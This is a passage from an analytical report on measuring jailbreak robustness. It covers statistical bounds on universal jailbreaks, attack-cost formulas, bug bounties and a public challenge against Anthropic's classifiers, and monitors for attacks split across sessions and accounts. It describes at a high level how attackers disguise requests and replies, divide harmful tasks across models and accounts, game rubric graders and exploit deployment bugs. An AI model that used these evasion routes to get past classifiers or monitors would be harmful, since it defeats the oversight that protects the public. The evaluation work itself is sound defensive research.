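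### What no successes in 1,000 trials rules out

Treat the 1,000 random variants as a simple random sample. If a share $p$ of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance that the sample contained none would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. Among 100 million variants, that still allows about 300,000 universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. To rule out even one with the same confidence, the team would have to test about 95 million variants.

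The bound is looser for any single core strategy, since each had only about 43 random variants. No successes in 43 trials gives an upper bound of nearly 7% on the success rate. The random search could therefore miss a serious weakness to one kind of story or document.

The expert variants are better evidence that these two models are hard to break. If skill raised the success rate against them as much as it did against Grok and Gemini, 500 expert failures would imply a share of universal jailbreaks well below 0.3%. Some evidence supports that assumption, since expert and random variants did best against the same models in the same domains. But the comparison covers only the two weak models, and one person chose all 500 variants, so nobody can put a confidence interval on the conclusion.

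The worst-case formula gives the same result whether one variant in 100 million succeeds or 300,000 do, but an attacker would need much longer to find the single one. FAR.AI therefore reports how hard it is to find a jailbreak. This measure also helps clarify the standard's requirement that models resist any "known or readily discoverable instance" of the listed attacks.

### Putting a price on the search

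The averages of $58 and $278 are what the team spent testing each model with random variants, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives an average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and wants to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also model somebody who tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it fails more than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. That many tests are enough to tell, fairly reliably, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

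$$c \times \big[8 + s\,(103-8)\big] \times \frac{1}{u} \times r$$

where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of candidates that survive the screen, and $u$ is the average chance that a candidate passes both tests. The factor $r$ corrects for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one idea are worth less to an attacker than ten separate ideas, so $r$ rises above 1 when the successful candidates share most of their building blocks.

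Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates survive the screen, one in fifty passes both tests, and $r$ is 2. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the whole search takes 1,750 attempts and costs $87.50. An attacker who skipped the screen and tested every candidate 103 times would pay about $515.

With the team's actual data, this method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. Changing the method can reverse the order of domains. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24, and its most expensive by this method, at $206. Many of the cyber jailbreaks probably resembled one another or only just reached 75%, and the method discounts both kinds. The ranking of the four models is steadier. When the team varied the size of the screen, Gemini's median cost ranged from $285 to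 $3,300, but Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, and Claude and GPT stayed at the top.

For those two, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,200. This figure comes from the same 95% bound as before. It is identical for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5, so it seems to reflect how much searching FAR.AI did more than how strong each model is. The formula gives an expected cost, so a lucky attacker would pay less, although Timm and colleagues describe the figure as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of variants were universal, someone trying them at random would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one in the first hundred, for less than a third of the expected cost.

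The launch statement also overstates the technical results when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. That figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and neither random nor expert variants produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and will only try fixed combinations. The time an attack takes is another measure of its difficulty, and it can include adaptive work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system tested eventually broke. The increase is a real improvement for the defender, but a model can pass a test made of fixed attacks and still be jailbroken by someone who spends a working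 day on it.

By November 2026, newer models were being tested against a different list of attacks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, draws on attacks from the company's public red-teaming competitions and reports the chance that one attempt obtains forbidden help. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would produce at least one success about 25% of the time against the first model and 69% against the second. One success is far less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures do not contradict FAR.AI's zeros.

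### The grader behind the count

A list of inputs is not enough to determine whether an attack worked, because somebody still has to decide which replies count as harmful. The 360 requests required the same kind of decision. Outside experts checked the technical half of them for possible legitimate uses. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains, because the same materials and procedures are also used in industry and teaching.

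Timm and colleagues use GPT-5.4-mini to grade replies. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the original request, and how much of a rubric's harmful content it contains. The rubrics list points that a jailbroken DeepSeek model made when it answered the same request. A reply counts as a success if it scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 on the rubric. The grader does not check whether the information is correct.

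FAR.AI's grader has an easier job than an output classifier in use, because it is given the attacker's goal and a list of points to look for. A classifier has to infer the user's goal from a disguised exchange, so a developer could not simply install the grader as a filter.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grader by labelling 600 replies. A second person labelled a fifth of them, and the two sets of labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The grader matched the final human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. The 89.0% is slightly inflated because the team rechecked only the 84 replies on which the grader and labeller disagreed. Changing 18 of those labels to match the grader raised the figure from 86.0%.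 The grader and labeller may both have been wrong on some of the replies where they agreed.

Because the grader misses some successes, a variant has to work on considerably more requests to count as a universal jailbreak. If the grader's mistakes are spread evenly, a variant that works on 75% of requests will score only about 58%, and a variant has to work on about 98% to score 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, as Timm and colleagues say, and the zeros for the other two models are weaker evidence than they seem.

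The validation also doesn't show how often the grader misses a successful jailbreak of Claude or GPT. The sample included 100 random replies from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the end the labellers found no successful jailbreaks among them. That is reassuring about the models, since people read the replies directly, but it gave the team no successes on which to test the grader.

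### An earlier list, for the 2025 classifiers

Anthropic had also needed a list of attacks to test its chemical-weapons classifiers. Sharma and colleagues combined elements from published jailbreaks, their own red teaming and various text transformations, and applied the combinations to ten questions. They discarded any attempt that failed to get a harmful reply from a helpful-only model, because a prompt that fails without safeguards can't be used to test them. The 5,681 held-out attacks came from this collection.

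Grading again depended on an output rule, though a looser one than FAR.AI's. A language model first turned any disguised reply back into plain English. To count as a success, the reply then had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in helpful-only answers and at least two harmful topics, and pass a last check that it answered the original question. By this standard, the classifiers cut the success rate of the held-out attacks from 86% to less than 5%.

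No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that the classifiers also stop universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's 75% threshold would be harder for the defender to meet, because a technique that got answers to eight of the ten questions would count as universal, which it would not if all ten were required.

The success rate without classifiers depends heavily on which attacks are listed. The team also ran a random tenth of the prompts from its bug bounty against a model with refusal training but no classifiers. About 14% succeeded, compared with 86% of the constructed attempts. Even a helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the bounty prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. The two tests used different questions and grading thresholds, so part of the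 gap between 14% and 86% has other causes. With both classifiers running, 0.5% of the bounty prompts succeeded.

The classifiers' thresholds, the scores at which the system stops a prompt or a reply, also depend on the particular attacks in the collection that Anthropic's researchers constructed. To set the thresholds, the team tried many combinations and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in this dataset while staying under fixed limits on false positives.

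## Whether a single exchange shows the harm in it

A classifier can only act on evidence in the text it reads, however Anthropic chooses the attacks it tunes its thresholds on. Defenders of output rules argue that the output must contain this evidence, because an expert classifier can read whatever a novice can. Critics point out that the novice may also have read other text, such as last week's answers or the output of another company's model. The two sides disagree about how much a classifier has to read to detect the harm.

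### From the reply to the exchange

Suppose a reader asks the bookseller's assistant whether the cook did it, and the assistant answers "Yes." A classifier needs the question as well as the reply to detect that this breaks the rule. This can happen even when the reader isn't trying to trick anyone, because people normally leave out of an answer whatever the question already contains.

Anthropic's 2025 pair of classifiers had this weakness, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways attackers exploited it. Some scattered a harmful request through innocent material so that the input classifier failed to recognise it. Others obtained replies that looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question. An exchange classifier addresses the second problem directly. It also catches some scattered requests, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces to answer, and the request is easier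 to recognise once it starts.

The experimental support for the change is weaker than the argument for it. Per attempt, red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often as in the older pair, but they found only two. At the older pair's rate they would have expected about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The figures for ordinary users are also encouraging. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the pair, although Anthropic had set both to refuse 0.1% of the same public collection of chats. The comparison is rough because the systems guarded different Claude models, but reading the question may well show that a suspicious-looking reply is harmless as often as it shows that an innocent-looking one is harmful.

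### What disguise costs the attacker

Hiding the question or the answer gives the model extra work, which may make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss in Claude Opus 4 for two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the reply. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

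Either attack would work poorly for a novice who cannot check the answers. If disguises typically spoiled answers in this way, a developer could count the effect as a second line of defence, because attackers would need disguises to get past the filter.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this hope at Anthropic a few months later in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and tested them on GPQA Diamond and four sets of multiple-choice biology questions, on hazardous knowledge, laboratory protocols, cloning and virology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

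Much of the difference probably comes from decoding. In a sample of transcripts, models that decoded the question also tended to answer it correctly, and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. The remaining loss may matter less than it seems, because attackers also benefit from better models. On all five sets, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored Sonnet 4.5 working normally.

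Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average accuracy loss is not quite what a defender needs. Some elaborate codes did get past, but they reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. The strongest attack in the study evaded the classifiers almost every time, with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe. The advice is sound for question answering, because one good attack is enough if people can share it.

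Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer work. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which takes the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on hazardous biology, which takes the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model works through many steps with tools, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced a helpful-only Opus 4.6's performance by about 40%. But OpenAI's best automated jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6's success at hacking tasks, so a long task does not guarantee a large loss. The biology results also come from one company's models and from harmless questions, and a model that had lost all its ability would still get some multiple-choice answers right by guessing.

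### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

An attacker who splits a harmful task across several exchanges, as in the combination argument, may leave no single exchange that is harmful, whereas an attacker who only disguises the task still leaves the harm in the exchange.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on this problem. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that does not refuse them. In one test the attacker wanted working programs that each contained a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never produced one and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time. The benefit was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good at the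 task. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and 31.3% when combined with Claude.

Claude contributed ordinary, secure code to this work. A perfect classifier would have passed it, and Anthropic could have searched the whole account without finding the harmful step, which was done with a different model.

Glukhov and colleagues later tried the same approach on dangerous knowledge. They had a small model break hazardous biology questions into innocent-looking ones and put them to a larger model behind Llama Guard filters. By their measure, this leaked an average of 0.59, compared with 0.28 for a conventional jailbreak run by the same small model. For someone who starts with a one-in-four guess, those scores correspond to being about 64% and 46% sure of the right answer. Dividing the questions also set off the filters less often, at 0.03 flags per attack instead of 0.13.

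Such tests are weak evidence of capability gain if the attacker's own model could have answered the questions anyway. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore kept only questions that weak models got wrong and guarded models refused. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised that to 18.7%, and dividing the task raised it to 50.6%. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was easier to jailbreak, the best jailbreak did about as well as dividing the task. Attackers therefore have most reason to divide their tasks when a model refuses reliably, and better refusals may lead more of them to do so.

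The pieces were also hard to detect. A version of Llama Guard trained on examples of both attacks had an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on pieces of divided questions. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a harmful item above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the team labelled each piece by the question it came from. Some pieces labelled harmful may be questions that any biology student would ask, and a detector that passed them would have judged their content correctly.

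In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested more directly whether it matters that a model sees all the pieces. They gave nine models the parts of two tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device, in three ways. An attack succeeded if it met half the points on a rubric. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained every part, 26% when the parts came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session.

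Two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers met none of the points for the incendiary device, no matter how the parts were presented. It may have recognised dangerous pieces in isolation, or it might also refuse similar requests from a film crew or a school. Isak and Dressman did not test such requests.

### Letting the monitor read more

One remedy is a monitor that reads the whole conversation. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of software agents, some of which were carrying out harmful tasks that had been split into steps. Each monitor was allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of the split attacks, so most of them included a step that looked bad by itself. A monitor that judged the latest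 action in the context of the whole conversation caught 94.3%, with an AUC of 0.95.

These monitors were much worse at identifying when harm occurred. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33–50% of the divided attacks. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Most of the monitors also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent went on to refuse. An early alarm may be welcome if the task involves a weapon, but it suggests that the monitors respond partly to how dangerous the subject sounds rather than to what the agent has done.

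A monitor that sees the whole conversation can still fail if it judges the wrong thing. The team also tested attacks in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. A monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, because the harmless transcripts contained the same instruction and differed only in that the agent ignored it. When the monitor judged the agent's latest action instead, using the same text, its AUC was 0.985.

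To follow one user across conversations, Isak and Dressman start from an expert's list of the components that an attack requires. After session $j$, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and records which components they supplied, as a row of ones and zeros $v_j$. The account's total is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts as supplied if any session supplied it. In the bookseller's case the components would be the alibis of the four innocent suspects. If Monday's session gives the first and Tuesday's the second, the rows 1000 and 0100 combine to 1100, and the system might flag the account at three out of four. Repeated questions and harmless sessions leave the total unchanged, so an attacker cannot dilute it.

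This method caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. The published rates imply that false alarms rose from three to six in 168 harmless cases. But a simpler method, which showed a model the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's history, caught 72.0%, or about five fewer attacks. Most of the improvement therefore came simply from looking across sessions. The harmless cases were mostly everyday chats and failed attacks, so the test does not show how often the system would flag a web developer who regularly builds login pages and password-reset emails.

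Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had tried a similar approach in 2025, keeping up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts for a model to review together. With Llama 3 70B as the reviewer, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by mixing in enough harmless questions, and the researchers assumed that each attacker kept one identity.

People who misuse models sometimes use several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model divides a hacking task among agents on separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught about 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly every attack divided within a single conversation. Their defence groups similar requests from different accounts and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model review it as a whole.

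The table compares narrow and wide views in three of these studies. The last two rows differ in how much harmless traffic surrounded the attack. In both, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. That generous rule is probably why the ordinary monitor scores so far above 20% here.

| Study | Narrow view | Wide view | Caught, narrow | Caught, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
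| Pramod and colleagues | One message | Conversation | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Isak and Dressman | One session | Account | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 10 times as much harmless traffic | One agent's context | Many accounts | 75.0% | 81.1–87.2% |
| The same, 100 times as much | One agent's context | Many accounts | 55% | 65.8% |

A wider view helped every time, but it helped less as the harmless traffic grew. A real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The result in the last row also came with refusals in 1.47% of harmless conversations, about 30 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its newest exchange-level system, though the figures cover different subjects and kinds of traffic.

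Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The operators had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting separate sessions. For its most capable models, Anthropic now requires safeguards that cover a retained window of usage, reasoning that some misuse can only be detected across many requests.

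### Where the view would have to end

A defender of output rules can accept all of this and enlarge the rule so that $H$ contains whole histories instead of single replies. The bookseller would then forbid any set of answers that clears everyone except the cook. The rule still describes what the assistant produced, and nobody has to list prompts. Isak and Dressman's method nearly does this already, since it reads only the assistant's outputs. But it needs a list of the ways harmless components can add up to an attack, and they concede that it will miss any combination that no expert has written down. Pramod and colleagues argue more generally that any written specification will be incomplete, because nobody can know every harmful aim in advance.

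The harder problem is deciding how much history to judge. A company can examine the exchange, the conversation, the account, or a group of accounts that seem to belong together, but an attacker can always open another account or use a competitor's model. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the harmful step used a model that anyone could download, where no company keeps a record. Privacy protections further limit what a company can see. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, business customers can keep the relevant activity data in a cloud that they control and have their own staff review what the monitoring flags. That arrangement presumably makes it harder for Anthropic to connect activity across customers.

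Downloadable models also weaken the argument that a novice would have to ask the guarded model how the parts of a task fit together. In the attack by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the planner was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people can run privately. It solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone in a standard setup, but solved 36.7–40.0% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the goal. These were computer exercises, and planning months of laboratory work may be much harder to hand over to a model. Still, the company that runs the guarded model can no longer be sure of seeing the plan just because a novice needs help making it.

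Judging whole accounts rather than single exchanges also makes innocent users look more suspicious. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent, an account with 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one flag. A company that reviews accounts therefore needs more evidence than a single flag, so a patient attacker can trigger an occasional flag without the company acting on it.

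The objection shows that a company can't define misuse entirely by what its own model writes. It is a much weaker reason to examine only single exchanges. Crossing each boundary takes time or accounts, and many attackers are careless. During two months of red teaming, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same attack under different user names. The red-teamers also learned to make related requests look unrelated, which delayed review until the team changed the grouping method.

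An experiment could show how far the view needs to extend. It would start with harmful tasks that people cannot complete using search engines and unguarded models. Skilled attackers would then divide the tasks however they liked, with new accounts and outside models allowed, while a monitor with view $u$ tried to stop them. The view might be a single exchange, an account or a group of linked accounts. Adapting the measure of capability gain that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use, the result for each view would be

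$$\Delta(u) = r_u - r_0$$

where $r_u$ is the share of tasks the attackers complete before the monitor stops them, and $r_0$ is the share they complete without the guarded model. Every monitor would need the same false-positive rate, measured on the work of real chemists and security engineers.

If $\Delta$ were close to zero when the monitor read single exchanges, a rule about exchanges would be enough in practice. If it were close to zero only when the monitor read whole accounts, the company would also need a reliable way to know who its users are. If the gain were large even with the widest view available to the company, no rule about its own outputs could prevent the misuse. None of the teams above ran the whole experiment. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured both gain and detection, but they used multiple-choice questions and attackers who kept one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues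 let attackers adapt and change accounts, but used public hacking exercises instead of real misuse.

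## What bug bounties and red teaming measure

Developers already run something like that experiment, though they count broken safeguards instead of completed harmful tasks. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In red teaming, it asks employees, contractors or a government institute to look for them. These attackers can type anything and change their approach after every failure, so they try inputs that no fixed list contains. Defenders of output rules therefore argue that surviving thousands of hours of attack is good evidence that a system's rules hold for any input, while sceptics think it is evidence only about the particular people who attacked it.

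### The rules of the first bounty

Anthropic ran its first bug bounty on the constitutional classifiers in 2024 through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications, used Claude 3 Opus to grade applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the 405 highest scorers. Screening for ethics is sensible before asking strangers to extract weapons information, but it excludes some of the people the classifiers are meant to stop.

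Each participant received a description of the system's architecture and ten fixed questions about CBRN weapons. The team had chosen questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning one strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions. A universal jailbreak would earn up to $15,000, and a strategy that worked on fewer questions earned less.

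A rubric determined whether a reply was detailed enough. A helpful-only model answered each question several times, and a language model listed the technical points that the answers had in common. A grader then counted how many of those points each participant's reply contained. The reply passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. For example, if those answers averaged ten points out of twelve, a reply needed five to pass. For most of the programme, participants could see which of their replies had passed and resubmit once. A novice outside the programme would get no such help, so in this respect the test was harder on the defender than real misuse would be.

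The team also estimated how many hours participants had spent. They divided the usage logs into intervals of fixed length and counted every interval in which a participant sent a query. They chose the length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which may be too high if people overstated their hours. Of the 405 people invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The estimate comes to about 26 hours per active participant over two months.

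### What the participants found

Participants submitted 113 reports. The team set aside 28, most of which were not applicable or concerned the wrong subject. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions at half the detail of a helpful-only model, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

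One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the participant had benefited from a bug that released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to the deployment code, not the classifier. That is fair, but the participant still received the text. An output rule protects people only if the surrounding software blocks what the classifier flags, so attacks on a complete product can expose failures that a test of the classifier alone would miss. During later development and red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that other infrastructure bugs could also work as jailbreaks.

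Most of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some participants replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vague or innocent ones, and others asked for very long replies that happened to contain many of the rubric's points. In the bookseller's case, a rubric for the murderer's identity might give a point each for mentioning the cook, the soup and a missing key. A reader could request a long essay on country-house kitchens and get all three points without learning who did it. One reply the team examined scored 8 out of 12, compared with 10 for a helpful-only answer, although it described a generic process and lacked the context someone would need to cause harm.

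These false successes strengthen the main result, since no participant found a universal jailbreak even under lenient grading. But they also mean that participants spent some of the 4,720 hours fooling the grader. A reply with half the detail earned as much as a complete one, so participants had little reason to look for attacks that gave complete answers. Sharma and colleagues accept that better incentives might have led to stronger attacks. This version of the classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it harder to jailbreak but too strict for a commercial product.

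### Which classifier stopped the attacks

The team's rerun of a random tenth of the bounty prompts also shows what each classifier added. The success rate was about 16% against a helpful-only model, 14% with refusal training, 2% after adding the input classifier, and 0.5% after adding the output classifier too. Out of every 1,000 prompts, refusal training stopped about 20 that would have worked on a helpful-only model. The input classifier stopped another 120, and the output classifier stopped 15 of the remaining 20.

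Although Anthropic's rule describes content, most of the measured protection came from a filter on prompts. But the output classifier might have caught many of the same 120 attacks if the team had added it first, and the comparison does not include a version with the output classifier alone.

An average over prompts also doesn't measure what an attacker can achieve, because someone who finds the one prompt in 200 that works will use it again. Most of the prompts failed, including the 84% that got nothing harmful even from a helpful-only model. A redesigned set of classifiers did even better on the same prompts while wrongly refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but nobody had written those prompts to beat the new version.

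### A week of public attacks

Anthropic's public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The number who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count apparently excludes anyone who failed it.

On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in all. Both the prizes and the extra days of practice may have helped.

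Only one of the four entrants, a team of two, had what the organisers considered a universal jailbreak. They called a second borderline, because its author had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some of the others. The remaining two entrants got detailed answers to every question with methods that did not qualify as universal. This distinction makes sense if the worry is a novice who copies one jailbreak from the internet, but all four count as successes if the worry is an attacker who can adapt.

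On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, the company announced that someone had found one.

The challenge was easier than real misuse because it had an automated grader and because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. But most participants ran it again, and the organisers estimate that a better grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. The challenge also lasted only a week, and an attacker with a serious purpose could keep working after the prizes had gone.

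### Counting serious failures

Anthropic (2025) announced a bug bounty programme in May that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the programme ended, the participants moved on to Claude Opus 4. Universal jailbreaks are too rare to be much use for comparing systems, so Cunningham and colleagues instead count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get a model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

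The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals to their counts. For 13 vulnerabilities, the interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2. If the expected number were 6.9, 13 or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 22.2, 13 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For 2 vulnerabilities, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing each limit by the number of queries gives a rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
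|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and output classifier | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, and the exchange classifier's interval covers almost all of the older pair's. Even the largest difference, between the first and last rows, could easily be due to chance. If those two systems were equally strong, the 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably for the final system about 15% of the time.

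Combining the three newer systems, which all read the prompt and reply together, gives a clearer result. Participants found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, or about 8 per million. If the newer systems were no better than the older pair, a difference this favourable to them would arise about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but it barely helps to identify which of the three designs is strongest.

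Even this comparison assumes that nothing else changed, but for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones with their rubrics for practice, and raised the top prize to $35,000. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice should have made attackers better, but lower payments for partial success may have discouraged some from submitting attacks that would have counted as high-risk. The Poisson calculation also treats vulnerabilities as independent events, so it understates the uncertainty if one talented person found several. Query counts are an imperfect measure of effort too, because software can send thousands of queries in the hour a person might spend thinking about one.

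Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older pair were universal at the half-detail threshold. Participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one, about as long as the average active participant had spent on the first bounty. The exchange classifier had one universal vulnerability at that threshold, which took 100 hours to find. A programme in which most people work for a day or two each may total thousands of hours and still include few attempts that long.

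Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But at the older pair's rate of four in 695,000 queries, they would be expected to find only about 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. The final system's single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. This is also partly an effect of small numbers. If vulnerabilities in every system took an average of 30 hours to find, with exponentially distributed times, the fastest of 13 would take a little over two hours on average, and the fastest of one would take 30. Cunningham and colleagues use the rate per query as their main measure because the others depend more on how much testing each system received.

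### Attackers outside the programme

Bounty participants sent the two-stage cascade 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got every question answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is strong evidence for the sceptics, because the rule and the classifiers were the same in both cases, and the bounty's participants had missed inputs that broke them.

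In February 2026, a team led from the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated universal attack on Anthropic's classifiers (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). The attack took months of research and very many flagged attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also measured how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time also depends on the type of harm. In the talk published by FAR.AI, Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had invested in defending against biological misuse, so a figure for biology does not apply to the rest of a harm taxonomy.

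According to The Decoder, the institute's computer security experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak obtained forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. When red teaming leads to repairs like these, the published result may describe a system that no longer exists.

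For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company also says it reproduces each jailbreak that people report, fixes it and tests again. An automated search on this scale can cover more inputs than any group of people, but it is limited to the kinds of attack the software can generate.

### Claude Fable 5 before and after launch

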